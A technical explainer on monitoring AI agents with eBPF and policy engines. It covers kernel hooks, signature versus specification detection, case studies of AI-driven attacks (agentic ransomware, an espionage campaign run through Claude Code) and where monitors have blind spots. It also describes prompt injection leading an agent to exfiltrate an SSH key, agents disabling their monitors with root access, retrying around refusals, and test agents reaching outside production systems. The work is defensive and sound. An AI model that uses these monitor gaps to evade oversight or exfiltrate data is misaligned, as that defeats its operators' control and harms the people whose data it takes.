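# Runtime Monitoring of AI Agents with eBPF and Policy Engines

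## AI agents, the Linux kernel and policy engines

Runtime monitoring of AI agents means recording what an agent does on a computer while it works and checking those actions against written rules, so that a security team can notice or stop harmful ones. On Linux, much of the recording is done with eBPF, which runs small, verified programs inside the operating-system kernel without changing the kernel's code. A policy engine does the checking. It is software that takes a proposed or observed action and returns a decision. Both tools predate AI agents, and engineers have used eBPF to trace ordinary server software since about 2015. An agent is harder to predict than a web server because a language model composes its commands during the task. Those commands run with the credentials the agent was given.

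### The parts of an agent

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu et al., 2025) divides an agent into a language model that reasons, a framework that executes tools, and a control loop that carries prompts and results between them. The framework and the loop make up most of the agent harness. According to *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026), the harness keeps the session, routes tool calls, mediates access to the shell, files and network, and returns results to the model. Claude Code and Codex are widely used programming agents of this kind.

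The model produces only text, so it cannot open a file itself. It can emit a tool call, which is a structured request to read a file or run a command, for example. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. Some tools are narrow, such as one that looks up a ticket by number, but a shell tool accepts any command line. This makes it very useful for programming but hard to monitor, because one call can start a script that touches thousands of files, and the harness can log only the call, not what the script does to each file.

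Tool results come back to the model in the same stream as the user's instructions, so text that an attacker has planted in a web page or a README file can steer the agent. This attack is called prompt injection. An agent can also do damage without an attacker, by misreading the task or planning badly. The system-level actions may look the same in either case.

### From a request to system calls

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in the login code of a web application. A plausible run goes like this:

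1. The harness sends the request to the model, along with a description of the available tools.
2. The model returns a tool call to search the source code. The harness starts a shell, the shell starts a search program, and the search program opens several hundred files.
3. The model returns an edit, and the harness writes it to one file.
4. The model asks for the test suite. The harness starts another shell, which starts Python, which opens the test files and connects to a package server to fetch a missing library.
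5. The test output goes back to the model, and the loop repeats until the model returns an answer with no tool call in it.

The developer made one request, and the harness handled a few tool calls. The operating system carried out thousands of operations, and any effect on the machine came from those operations.

All of them went through the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls the hardware and shares it among programs. Everything else, including the harness, the shell and Python, runs in user space, where the processor stops a program from directly reaching the disk, the network card or another program's memory. A program that needs one of these makes a system call, which passes the kernel a request with arguments. The kernel then either does the work or returns an error.

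The system call `openat` opens a file, `read` and `write` move data, `connect` opens a network connection and `execve` starts a program. Zheng and colleagues list calls for a request to find and fix a bug in an authentication module: `openat2` to read source files, `execve` to run the compiler `gcc` and `execve` to run `python` for the tests. In their paper on *Tether*, a policy engine for agents that work in a terminal, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) report that uploading a file with `curl` produces `openat`, `read`, `connect` and `sendto`, and copying one with `cp` produces `openat`, `read` and `write`.

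These records are exact but give little context. A `write` call identifies its target by a small number that the kernel assigned when the program opened the file, so a monitor has to track which number belongs to which path to report which file changed. The records also don't show why the agent made a call, so an `openat` on a password file looks the same whether the agent is checking a configuration or preparing to steal the file.

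A monitor also has to know whose calls it is looking at. A new process on Linux usually begins when an existing one makes a copy of itself, with a call such as `fork`, and the copy then loads a different program with `execve`. The kernel records the parent of each process, and the chain of parents and children forms a process tree. For the test run above it might look like this, with the kernel's process numbers in brackets:

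```
harness (4100)
└─ bash (4177)
   └─ python, running the tests (4178)
      ├─ gcc (4190)
      └─ git (4203)
```

Only its place in the process tree connects a `gcc` process to an agent. AgentSight therefore follows process creation, and its kernel-side filter passes on events only from the agent and its descendants. Process IDs alone are a poor key for these records because the kernel reuses an ID after its process ends. *ContractWarden* (2026), a design for limiting the damage an agent can do, points to a safer alternative in eBPF storage attached to the kernel's own object for a process or file. Data stored this way cannot be mistaken for data about a later process with the same ID.

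### How an eBPF program gets into the kernel

*eBPF Documentation*, the introduction on the project's own site, describes two ways to add new functionality to the kernel before eBPF. An engineer could change the kernel's source code, persuade its maintainers to accept the change and wait years for the new version to spread. Or the engineer could write a kernel module, which any new release might break and which could corrupt the kernel if it contained a mistake. eBPF is a third option. Its name comes from the Berkeley Packet Filter, an older mechanism for selecting network packets, but it no longer stands for anything.

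An engineer writes an eBPF program in a restricted form of C, and a compiler turns it into bytecode, which is a compact set of instructions that do not depend on the type of processor. A loader then passes the bytecode to the kernel through the `bpf` system call. Under the usual settings, the kernel accepts it only from a process that runs as root (the administrator account) or has the `CAP_BPF` privilege. Few security teams write these programs themselves, because tools such as Falco and Tetragon supply them and let users configure them with rules.

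The kernel next runs its verifier over the program. The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* describes two stages. The verifier first examines the possible jumps between instructions and rejects any program with unreachable instructions. It then simulates the paths through the program from the first instruction, tracking the type and range of values each register may hold. It skips a branch only if an earlier, accepted state already covers it. The verifier rejects a program that reads a register before writing to it or accesses memory outside the area it may use. Early versions rejected all loops, but the verifier now accepts a loop if it can establish that the loop will end.

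These checks limit what a security rule in the kernel can do. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) designs its policy language around them, giving up some expressive power so that the resulting programs pass. A rule can easily compare a file path or a port number under these limits, but it cannot run a language model to judge a command. The verifier establishes only that a program is safe to run, so a monitor that blocks the wrong file can still pass.

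After verification, the kernel translates the bytecode into the processor's own instructions, and the loader attaches the program to a hook, a point in the kernel or in another program where eBPF code can run. The program then runs each time execution reaches that point. Any data it needs later goes into a map, a table in kernel memory that persists between runs. Programs on different hooks can share a map, and user-space software can also read and write it. A loader might fill a map with the process IDs of running agents, while a program on the file-opening hook checks it at every call.

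Events usually leave the kernel through a ring buffer, a fixed-size area of memory that eBPF programs fill and a user-space program empties. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF ring buffer*, all processors can share one buffer, so the start and exit of a process come out in the right order even if they happened on different processors. When the buffer is full, an attempt to reserve space fails immediately instead of waiting, which keeps the monitor from stalling the machine but loses the event. A monitor should count these failures so that an analyst can tell whether a gap in the log means the agent was idle or the buffer was full.

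### Which hooks observe and which can deny

Four kinds of hook matter for watching agents.

| Hook | Where it sits | Use with an agent | Can it deny the action? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracepoint | A fixed point that kernel developers placed in the code | Recording each program the agent starts | No |
| Kprobe | Almost any instruction in the kernel, chosen at run time | Recording the arguments of a network connection | Not in normal use |
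| Uprobe | A chosen point in a user-space program or library | Reading the agent's exchange with the model outside its encryption | No |
| LSM hook | A security decision point in the kernel | Refusing to open a file or create a socket | Yes |

Tracepoints are the most stable of these. In *Using the Linux Kernel Tracepoints*, Desnoyers describes each as a hook that is "on" when somebody has connected a probe to it and otherwise adds almost no overhead. The list in *The Linux Kernel Tracepoint API*, by Baron and Cohen, includes some tracepoints that fire immediately before an operation, so Galletta simplifies in saying that tracepoints run their programs after an event has occurred. Even those that fire beforehand cannot block the operation, because the functions in that list return no value for the kernel to act on.

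A kprobe needs no such preparation in the source code. The kernel copies the chosen instruction and replaces it with a breakpoint. When a processor hits the breakpoint, the handler runs, followed by the original instruction. Keniston, Panchamukhi and Hiramatsu, in *Kernel Probes (Kprobes)*, report that each hit takes 0.5 to 1 microsecond on a typical processor of 2005, and about a tenth of that when the kernel can use a jump instead of a breakpoint. They also warn that if the compiler has merged a small function into its callers, a probe on that function will miss those copies. The table has "not in normal use" because, as they note, a handler can modify kernel data structures or the saved registers of the function it is probing, for example to inject faults in a test, but monitoring tools that only want a record have no reason to do so.

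Uprobes work on programs outside the kernel. AgentSight places them on the functions `SSL_read` and `SSL_write` in encryption libraries such as OpenSSL, where the text passing between agent and model is unencrypted. It also uses a tracepoint to follow the process tree and kprobes to monitor system calls.

LSM hooks come from the Linux Security Modules framework, which the older access-control systems SELinux and AppArmor also use. The kernel runs the programs attached to a hook before a sensitive operation, and their return values determine whether it goes ahead. In the example in eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM*, the kernel creates a socket, the endpoint of a network connection, only if the attached program returns 0 instead of an error. Linux has supported attaching eBPF programs to these hooks, a feature known as BPF LSM, since 2020. The Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF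 Programs* (2020) includes a short program that returns the error "operation not permitted" when a process tries to change the protection of certain memory. The program first checks whether an earlier program on the same hook refused the operation and, if so, refuses it too, so that adding a second rule doesn't cancel the first.

LSM hooks also avoid a weakness of user-space monitors, in which a program can swap a file name after the monitor approves it but before the kernel reads it. An LSM program runs on the same path as the operation and, as Galletta notes, checks exactly the arguments that the kernel will use. Galletta's policy compiler accounts for the difference between the hooks by rejecting any rule that specifies a denial at a tracepoint, whereas other tools might accept the rule and silently fail to enforce it.

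### Policy engines

A hook supplies an event and, in the case of an LSM hook, a place to say no. Somebody still has to write down which events deserve a no. A policy engine applies those written rules, and it is easiest to picture as a function:

decision(who, action, target, context) → permit, deny or ask

"Who" may be a user account, an agent session or a process tree. The context is whatever else the rule needs, such as the task, the time, an approval or what the agent did earlier. An instruction like "Never push to main directly" needs little context. "Run the full test suite before committing" needs a memory of what has already run. Both come from the instruction files that Zheng and colleagues collected for *ActPlane* from public software projects. For the agent that is fixing the login bug, a small policy might give these results:

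| Action | Target | Context | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write | Login source file | The task covers this repository | Permit |
| Connect | Package server | The tests are running | Permit |
| Push | Main branch | No approval on record | Ask |
| Read | Private SSH key | Any | Deny, under an explicit rule |
| Connect | Unfamiliar server | Any | Deny, because no rule permits it |

The last row is an example of default deny, in which an engine refuses whatever its rules do not expressly permit. It is also common for an engine to allow whatever its rules do not forbid. In the worked example of Sistla and colleagues, a rule restricts uploads but no rule mentions copying, so the engine allows the copy. Default deny protects against harmful actions that nobody anticipated, but it also blocks unanticipated legitimate work, and a programming agent can do a lot of such work. A team may reasonably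 choose default deny for network destinations but not for every file in a build directory.

Many production harnesses have a second language model review each proposed command. This reviewer can weigh intent, which fixed rules cannot do, but Sistla and colleagues point out that it is probabilistic and is itself vulnerable to prompt injection. A policy engine, as the term is used here, always gives the same answer for the same inputs.

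Deciding whether to allow an action is separate from enforcing that decision. The enforcement point, where the decision is carried out, can be an LSM hook, the harness, or a gateway. A gateway is a service between the agent and remote tools that checks each request and holds the credentials. All three can use the same rules, but they differ in what information they have and how they can respond. An LSM hook returns success or an error and has no natural way to request a person's approval, whereas the harness or gateway can hold a request for ten minutes while a person reads it.

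*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for securing agents' actions, treats eBPF as suitable for fixed prohibitions on addresses, paths and system calls. It holds that a kernel monitor alone cannot make decisions that depend on the user's intent or the course of the session. The claim is too broad about the session, since Galletta's eBPF programs record earlier events in shared maps, but it is much stronger about intent, because system call arguments don't include what the user wanted.

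### Signatures and security operations

Most organisations already have people and software looking for attacks. Signature-based detection compares files, network traffic and commands with stored patterns of known attacks, such as the hash of a malicious file, a sequence of bytes or the address of a server that criminals use. A match raises an alert, which goes to a security operations team. Its analysts discard false alerts, investigate the rest, contain attacks by isolating machines or revoking credentials, and adjust the rules afterwards. The same team will normally receive the records of agents' actions. An agent that misuses its own permissions may match no stored pattern, so the analysts often have to judge whether an action belonged to the agent's task.

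### The trust assumption

All of this monitoring assumes that the kernel and the software that loads the policy are sound, and that the agent has no kernel privileges. The research systems make similar assumptions. Galletta trusts the kernel and its verifier, the policy compiler, the loader and the hardware. Sistla and colleagues trust the kernel and their own tracing and policy software, and treat kernel exploits as out of scope. In ActPlane, a privileged process loads the enforcement code and the main policy before the agent starts, and the agent cannot write to either.

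Preventing an agent from disabling its monitor is largely a matter of ordinary system administration. A process with enough privilege can detach an eBPF program from its hook, so an agent that runs as root, or can become root without a password, can switch off its monitor without an exploit. The agent should have its own unprivileged account, and the monitor should start before the agent does. The monitor also covers only the machine it runs on. If the agent uses a cloud service to start a job on another server, the monitor can detect the encrypted connection but not what the job does.

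The systems differ more in what they assume about the adversary. Sistla and colleagues assume the attacker controls the agent and knows the whole policy. Galletta assumes the attacker will not try to evade known policies, for instance by splitting a forbidden sequence across several processes. Galletta's assumption is hard to maintain for an AI agent, because the agent receives an error message each time an action is refused and can try another route.

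## What signatures catch and what they miss

Teams that start monitoring AI agents usually have signature-based detection already, and most of it is worth keeping because it takes few resources to run and rarely misidentifies attacks that have been used before. It is much less effective against an agent that causes harm using permissions its owner gave it, and better signatures would not help much.

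### How a signature matches

The simplest signature is a file hash. A function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and the monitor looks that number up in a table of hashes of known malicious files. The lookup takes about the same time whether the table holds a thousand entries or ten million. Two different files will practically never share a hash, so a match means the file is the one on the list. But changing a single character, even in a comment, gives the file a different hash.

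A byte-pattern rule tolerates small changes to a file because it looks for pieces of the file. Many analysts write these rules in the YARA language. A rule for a cryptocurrency miner might require the name of a mining program, the address of a mining pool and a file size under one megabyte. A scanner can search for thousands of patterns in one pass. The rule's precision depends on its author. For example, a rule that required only the word "miner" would also flag news articles about mining.

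Network rules apply signatures to traffic. Programs such as Suricata compare each connection with a list of addresses and domain names, or search requests for a combination of path and parameters that only an exploit for a particular flaw would contain. Encryption hides the contents of a request but not its destination, so rules about contents have to run where the traffic is unencrypted.

A log rule works on records that other software has written. A simple one might look like this:

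```
program = python3
parent  = database server
result  = alert
```

A database server seldom has a reason to start Python, so a rule that flags this should produce few false alarms on most machines. Log rules can also count events and, for instance, raise an alert after twenty failed logins from one address within a minute. A team can also run these rules over the events that eBPF programs send out of the kernel, since those are records too.

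Signatures need no training period, and an analyst who receives an alert can see which pattern matched and check it quickly. When one organisation publishes the hash or address from an attack, others can load it the same day. They can also search last year's logs for it, which may reveal an intrusion that nobody noticed at the time.

### New code, ordinary tools and valid calls

Signatures fail against AI-driven attacks for three different reasons, and only one of them has to do with generated code.

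A language model can write a new script for each target, so the hash and distinctive strings need not recur. Malware authors have varied the bytes of their programs for decades, typically by compressing or encrypting one program in many ways, but a scanner can often unpack such a file and recognize the program inside. Generated scripts may not share an underlying program. They often still have familiar parts, however, because they may exploit a known flaw, download a known program or contact a server used in earlier attacks.

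**Ordinary tools.** Most Linux servers have `curl`, `ssh`, `tar` and Python, and administrators use them every day. Human intruders also used such tools long before language models existed. An intruder who works with them brings no malicious file, and the hash of `curl` matches a legitimate program. A log rule can match a suspicious combination of arguments, but deployment scripts use many of the same combinations, and there are many ways to write a command with the same effect.

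Signatures can miss a harmful action when the call is valid. Suppose an agent uses a genuine token to delete a database backup. The token permits the deletion, the request has the right format, and the service reports success. This is routine if the owner asked for old backups to be deleted, but it may be a disaster if the agent misread the task. The requests in the two cases can be identical apart from the time, and neither contains anything malformed for a signature to match.

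A signature depends only on an event's contents. If harmful and harmless requests have the same mix of contents, any signature flags the same share of both, so its recall equals its false-positive rate. For example, a rule that catches 90% of the harmful deletions will also flag 90% of the harmless ones. Rewriting the pattern cannot separate them, so the monitor needs context from outside the request. The same problem arises when a person uses a stolen password.

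### Three documented attacks

Bill and Jones (2026), in *AI/LLM-Generated Malware Used to Exploit React2Shell*, describe an attack in which only the code was new. The attacker entered a honeypot, a machine left exposed on purpose to attract attackers, run by their employer, the security company Darktrace. The attacker got in through a container-management interface that had no password, and started a container that downloaded a Python script. The script looked for other servers with React2Shell, a flaw in a popular web framework, and installed XMRig, an open-source program that mines the cryptocurrency Monero. The attacker had earned about £5 and, Bill and Jones infer, infected 91 machines, since the mining pool's public statistics listed 91 workers for the attacker's wallet.

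Signatures could have matched much of this. React2Shell was already in the public vulnerability catalogue, and a network rule could match requests with the structure that triggers it. XMRig was a stock release from the project's own repository. The mining pool was public, so a byte-pattern rule for its address would have matched even the new script. The script's hash was the only thing no list could have contained before somebody captured a copy. Bill and Jones later published two hashes, a domain and an address.

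The honeypot exposed the attack, since nobody has a legitimate reason to start a container there. The evidence that a model wrote the script is weaker. It consists of unusually thorough comments, a line claiming an educational purpose and a positive result from GPTZero, a detector of AI-written text. Such detectors make mistakes, so AI authorship is likely but unproven. Bill and Jones recommend rapid patching, monitoring of exposed systems and behavioural detection. Darktrace sells behavioural detection, and Bill and Jones's evidence supports patching at least as strongly.

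*JADEPUFFER*, Clark's (2026) report for the security company Sysdig, describes a ransomware attack in which all three failures appear. JADEPUFFER is Sysdig's name for the operator, who apparently left the whole attack to a language model. The agent entered an exposed server through a known flaw in Langflow, a framework for building AI applications, and from there attacked a production database on another machine. It encrypted 1,342 configuration items and dropped the original tables. The program printed the encryption key once and nobody stored it, so paying the ransom would not have recovered the data.

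Signatures could easily have caught the entry. The Langflow flaw has a CVE number, and so does a 2021 login bypass that the agent tried against the configuration service. The agent also tried to forge a login token with a default key that has been public since 2020. On the Langflow server, it left a scheduled job that contacted the same address every 30 minutes. A network rule could match that traffic once someone had listed the address.

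Other lookups would have failed. Clark found no record of the contact email in any threat database, and the name of the table holding the ransom note matched no earlier campaign. The Bitcoin address in the note would also have been a poor indicator, because it is the standard example in Bitcoin's developer documentation and a rule matching it would flag copies of that documentation. Clark could not determine whether the model had reproduced the address from training data or the operator controlled the wallet.

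The agent wrote more than 600 distinct payloads during the operation. Much of the damage came from ordinary database statements run under the administrator's login, including calls to the database's own encryption function. Clark does not know how the attacker obtained that login. A log rule for the deletion of whole databases would have fired, but it would also fire during some migrations. Those false alarms may be acceptable on a production server where such deletions are rare.

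Sysdig captured the payloads in a monitored environment that contained text planted for an attacker to find. The agent acted on the meaning of that text in sessions weeks apart, which a conventional scanner would not do. Clark also points out that, after a failed login, the agent took only 31 seconds to send a 15-line correction that addressed the actual cause. Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) argues against alarm, and Clark agrees that none of the individual techniques were novel.

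Clark also suggests a new kind of signature that looks for comments like those in the payloads, which explained why each target was worth attacking. This rule is reasonable to add while it works, but an operator can probably defeat it by telling the model to leave out comments.

Stolen credentials mattered most in the third case. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by GTG-1002, its name for what it believes is a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group directed Claude Code at roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. It connected the agent to standard open-source tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, and developed little malware of its own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose targets and approved the main steps. The operators claimed to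 work for security firms and split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate on their own.

Anthropic lists no hashes or addresses, so we partly have to guess what a victim's signatures could have matched. Network rules commonly cover the default traffic of well-known scanners. Claude also tested stolen credentials across many internal systems, which usually leaves failed logins that a log rule can count. Once a password worked, Claude could log in to a database and run queries as the account's owner might, so nothing in the login or the queries would necessarily identify the activity as theft.

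Anthropic, which supplied the model, discovered the campaign when it noticed sustained activity in its records of Claude's use. It then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts. At peak the agent made several requests per second, far faster than a person could work. Anthropic does not report that any victim detected the intrusion first. No single victim could see the whole campaign as Anthropic could, so the case is better evidence for correlating many actions than for relying on any one sensor.

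In these attacks, signatures had their best chance when the attacker broke in or contacted outside infrastructure. A company's own agent doesn't have to do either, because it starts inside the network with working credentials and can cause harm using only the services the company told it to use. An agent can also cause harm outside the company without a human attacker. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* mentions that agents under evaluation at OpenAI and Anthropic reached other companies' production systems. Existing signatures are therefore likely to catch a smaller share of misuse by a company's own agents than of attacks like JADEPUFFER.

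### Signature, anomaly and specification

Signatures describe bad behaviour. The two main alternatives describe normal behaviour and permitted behaviour.

| Approach | What the monitor compares an event with | When it alerts | Main difficulty with agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signature | Patterns from known attacks | The event matches a pattern | Many harmful actions have no distinctive pattern |
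| Anomaly | A statistical model of past activity | The event is improbable under the model | A new task also produces unusual activity |
| Specification | A written account of permitted behaviour | The event falls outside it | Somebody must write the account and keep it current |

An agent fixing a login bug might read the developer's private SSH key and then use an ordinary program to connect to an unfamiliar server. A signature monitor raises an alert only if someone has listed that server or written a rule about reading keys. An anomaly monitor raises an alert if agents on this machine have not read the key before, but not if they use it every day to push code. A specification for the task permits neither action, so both violate it even if no attacker has done this before.

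Anomaly detection suits a web server, which runs the same few programs for months, but an agent might edit a style sheet on Monday and compile a database on Tuesday. A model of the agent's past activity that is broad enough to include both tasks can miss harmful actions, while a narrower one will raise an alert at every new project. If the agent misbehaves while the monitor is gathering its baseline, the monitor will treat that misbehaviour as normal. The approach is probably more useful for simple quantities, such as the number of files an agent reads or the rate of its requests. The request rates in the GTG-1002 campaign are an example.

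A specification needs no earlier example of an attack, so attackers gain little by writing new code. It can also require the agent to run the full test suite before committing, even though committing untested code matches no attack pattern. However, the monitor accepts everything the specification permits. If the policy lets the agent delete backups at any time, a disastrous deletion complies with it. To prevent this, the policy's author has to add a condition, such as a recorded approval, and the policy engine has to receive the information needed to check it along with the request.

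A policy may mix signatures and specifications. A rule that forbids any read of the SSH key works much like a signature, because it names one bad action and allows everything else. A rule that lists the allowed destinations and refuses all others is a specification. Under default deny, the author therefore has to anticipate the legitimate actions rather than the harmful ones.

### Which signature work runtime policy replaces

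eBPF monitoring can serve any of the three approaches, including signatures, though people sometimes present it as an alternative to them. A Falco rule, for example, might raise an alert when a database server starts a shell. This rule is a signature of behaviour, because somebody observed intruders doing this and wrote the pattern down. The page carrying Clark's report advertises a feed of expert-written Falco rules, "continuously updated as new threats are discovered". Antivirus companies distribute their signatures in much the same way.

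Behavioural signatures last longer than hashes. If a team wants to stop an agent from uploading source code, a filter on command text needs separate patterns for `curl`, `wget` and Python's network libraries, and it will still miss a script that the agent writes and then runs. A kernel rule can instead allow the agent's process tree to connect only to the package server and the code host. This rule covers all of those programs because they all connect through the kernel, but it does not prevent an upload to the code host itself.

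For that process tree, such a policy can replace most lists of forbidden command strings and most blocking based on lists of malicious addresses. These lists take constant work to maintain, and an agent can easily bypass them by accident, so analysts' time is probably better spent on the policy. The policy may also reduce the need to scan every generated script, if those scripts can reach few files and no unapproved servers.

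Elsewhere, runtime policy supplements signatures, because it does not scan incoming email, protect laptops that have no sensor or examine an uploaded file that a customer will open on another machine. An exploit may also reach a web server through a port that the policy must allow. Signatures also help analysts interpret a denial. If an agent was blocked from reaching an unlisted server, somebody might have forgotten to list a package mirror. But if the address also appears in a published report about a ransomware group, the team has an incident to investigate.

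Sysdig's own product for agents fits this division. According to Help Net Security, Sysdig AI Defense checks each action against a customer's policies, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for approval. Sysdig describes the product as a complement to existing endpoint protection, though the company would gain from claiming more. It also reports that the kernel records about seven processes for each action in an agent's log. This early vendor figure will vary with the work, but it suggests how much a rule could miss if it ran only on the harness's log.

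A sensible default is to keep automated hash and address feeds on every machine, including those that run agents, and exploit rules in front of services that accept outside traffic.

### Shirudo and temporary shields

Security teams can also use knowledge of a particular flaw to protect a system until its operators install the patch. They have long done this with network rules that reject exploit requests before they reach the service. Shirudo, an open-source project that OpenAI and Cisco launched on 23 November 2026, runs the check inside the running Linux system instead.

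OpenAI calls each check a shield. An AI agent investigates a vulnerability, writes a small program to block its exploitation, and tests the program against the exploit and legitimate requests. Operators can observe how the shield would affect their applications before enforcing it. If they approve it, the host verifies its cryptographic signature, which proves who authorised the program. The host then loads the shield without a restart. A Trusted Platform Module, a security chip in the machine, supports a verifiable record of which protections the host has loaded or removed.

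Borkmann and Fastabend (2026) gave Shirudo no configuration language because they think AI agents work better with code directly. This gives a shield's author more freedom, but a human reviewer must judge a program instead of a short rule. Shirudo also uses BPF LSM to protect its components from an attacker with root, who could otherwise detach them, though this still relies on a sound kernel.

OpenAI describes only one test, which involves Java4Shell, a memory-corruption flaw in OpenJDK's decoder for Base64, a common way to write binary data as text. Help Net Security's *Java4Shell OpenJDK flaw* (2026) cites the security company SentinelOne's observation that exploit traffic differs by application. The harmful value might arrive in a login header, a single sign-on message or an encoded email field, and a network rule would have to find it in each place after decryption. Every version reaches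 the same decoder, so a check there can cover them all.

OpenAI's programming agent Codex generated such a check, and the team attached it to a running Elasticsearch server, which stores and searches documents, without restarting it. The shield rejected the malicious input, and OpenAI reports that Elasticsearch kept running. The test covered only one application, and OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for wrongly rejected requests, added delay or success against variations of the exploit, so it is limited evidence of how reliable shields are in general.

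The launch materials present shields as protection until a patch is ready, but Oracle and the OpenJDK project had fixed Java4Shell on 17 November, six days before the launch. The test is better evidence of protection between a patch's release and its installation, which can still be a long time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Java4Shell Vulnerability Allows Remote Attacks on Major Java Apps* notes that each Java vendor releases its fixed build on its own schedule, and Hacktron's *Java4Shell* lists several unsupported Java versions that will get no fix. Hacktron also describes a simpler workaround, a start-up option that turns off the faulty decoding code. Operators must restart Java to apply it, so in this case the shield only saved them a restart.

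It is also unclear how much of the blocking eBPF did. Linuxiac, a Linux news site, reports that Shirudo can change an application's own bytecode where eBPF is not enough, and that the Java4Shell shield modified the decoder inside the Elasticsearch process. The test may have relied mainly on bytecode changes. Cisco (2026) also reports that Shirudo blocked exploits of a PHP flaw, which ITPro's *OpenAI and Cisco partner to fight AI bug avalanche* identifies as PHP2Shell, but neither source describes how that test worked.

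A shield is similar to a signature, but it describes the flaw instead of one attack on it. This makes it harder to evade by rewriting the exploit, but somebody still has to know about the flaw first. A shield for Langflow might have kept JADEPUFFER off the first server. It would not have stopped anyone who already had the database administrator's password, and it would not stop a company's own agent from misusing a valid token. The flaw also still needs to be patched. Cisco says the same of Live Protect, its earlier eBPF-based product for network switches, calling it a temporary control between maintenance windows.

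Cruzado reports in *Cisco and OpenAI Launch Shirudo for Linux Runtime Security* that Shirudo is a pre-release project and needs a specially patched kernel and a TPM 2.0 chip. For now, Tetragon and Falco's eBPF drivers also cannot load their programs on a host where Shirudo enforces its controls. A team that depends on either of them to record its agents would have to try Shirudo on a separate machine.

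## Choosing where to observe an agent

A policy engine can only evaluate the events that reach it, so a team has to place its sensors before writing rules. Software can record an agent's actions at up to four points: the harness that receives each tool call, the library that encrypts network traffic, the kernel, and a gateway in front of remote services.

| Observation point | What it records | What it misses | Can it block? | What the agent could alter |
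| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harness | Each tool call and its arguments, before the tool runs | What a command or script does once it starts | Yes, and it can ask a person first | The wording of a command, and the sensor's own rules if the agent may write to those files |
| Encryption library | The text of prompts, replies and web requests | Local file work, and traffic from programs that use another library | Not in normal use | Which program sends the data, and how it encodes the data |
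| Kernel | Processes, file opens and connections, including those of scripts | Purpose, the text of encrypted traffic, and work on other machines | Yes, at LSM hooks | File names, and the volume of events |
| Gateway | Requests to remote services and the credential behind each one | Local actions, and traffic that goes around the gateway | Yes, and it can ask a person first | The contents of a request, and its route if direct connections are open |

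The last column matters because an agent's commands often run with the developer's permissions. These commands can often change a sensor in the harness, but they cannot change a kernel sensor that runs as root or a gateway on another machine.

### One script at four points

Suppose a developer asks an agent to send new customer records to a partner company. The agent runs a script, `sync.py`, which reads `customers.csv` and posts its rows to the partner through the company's gateway. In simplified form, the four records might look like this:

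```
Harness
  tool: Bash   command: python3 sync.py   directory: /home/dev/shop

Encryption library
  5210 (python3) sends:
  POST /partner/import  {"rows": [["Ana Ruiz", "ana@example.com"], ...

Kernel
  5210  execve   python3 sync.py   parent: bash (5209)
  5210  openat   /home/dev/shop/customers.csv   read only
  5210  connect  10.0.0.8 port 443

Gateway
  session 83   POST partner.example/import   48 KB
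  token: partner-import   result: 200
```

A team with only the harness record would know that a script ran, but not what it did. An analyst could read `sync.py` afterwards, though the agent might have edited it in the meantime. The kernel record adds the file and the connection, but doesn't show whether the file's rows went into the request. It also doesn't show the partner company, because the address belongs to the gateway. The encryption library's record contains the customers' details, but not the file they came from. The gateway's record identifies the partner, the token and the amount of data, but the rows could have come from any file or database.

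Now suppose a prompt injection leads the agent to change the script so that it also sends the developer's private SSH key. The harness record of the run stays the same. The kernel record gains a line for opening the key, which is the clearest warning in any of the four records. To confirm that the key left the machine, an analyst would need the request body, from either the encryption library or a gateway that logs it. If the script encoded the key first, a simple text search of that body would not find it.

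For a programming agent, the best two records to keep are usually the harness's, which has the request, and the kernel's, which has its effects. The difference can be much larger than in this example, where one tool call started two processes. Sysdig reports about seven per logged action, based on its own product's telemetry. The company's technology chief, Loris Degioanni, says in Help Net Security that a mismatch between an agent's report and its recorded actions is itself a detection. That is a good principle, but extra processes alone can't count as a mismatch, because almost every shell command starts some.

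### Reading encrypted traffic

The encryption library is probably the hardest of the four points to cover reliably. *AgentLoupe* (2026), a research monitor, reads traffic through uprobes as AgentSight does, and uses keywords to identify prompts and replies. To support another agent, an engineer has to attach the hook to the right function in that agent's software. A harness may have its own copy of the library built into its program file, and a hook on the system's copy then records none of its traffic. A hook on OpenSSL also misses traffic from most programs written in Go, which normally use Go's own encryption code.

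*AgentLoupe* also keeps at most about 128 KiB of each captured record. A harness usually resends much of the conversation with every request, so a request in a long session can exceed that limit.

Tigera's *Why eBPF Is Useful for Watching and Sandboxing AI Agents* recommends using eBPF to control what a process may access, and a gateway that decrypts traffic to check what the process sends. Tigera sells security software for agents, but the technical argument holds. A uprobe can copy the text of a request, but an eBPF program can't interpret a prompt or reliably remove a customer's name from an outgoing request.

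### How Falco, Tetragon and Tracee collect kernel events

Falco, Tetragon and Tracee are open source and can record a great deal, but their default settings differ. A team that installs one without configuring it may record much less than it expects.

Falco attaches to tracepoints at the start and end of system calls. According to Falco's guide to dropped events, the kernel side copies events into buffers, normally one for each processor, and a largely single-threaded program in user space compares them with the rules. Falco's developers keep some of the filtering in user space because kernel filters can slow down the monitored application and have access only to the raw arguments of each call. The user-space program keeps tables of processes and open files, so a rule can refer to a file's path or a process's parent.

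By default, Falco traces only the system calls it needs to evaluate its enabled rules and keep its tables accurate. Falco's *Kernel Events* lists `write` among the calls that Falco typically ignores. Falco's *Modern eBPF probe is ready to shine* explains that, for some other calls, Falco reports that the call happened but not its arguments.

By default, Tetragon records even less. According to its *Use Cases*, it covers only the start and exit of programs. Recording files or connections requires loading a TracingPolicy, a file that names a hook and the arguments to match. On a fresh installation, the kernel record of `sync.py` would therefore have its `execve` line but neither of the other two. Tetragon applies the policy's filters inside the kernel, so it sends fewer events to user space. A policy can also kill a matching process.

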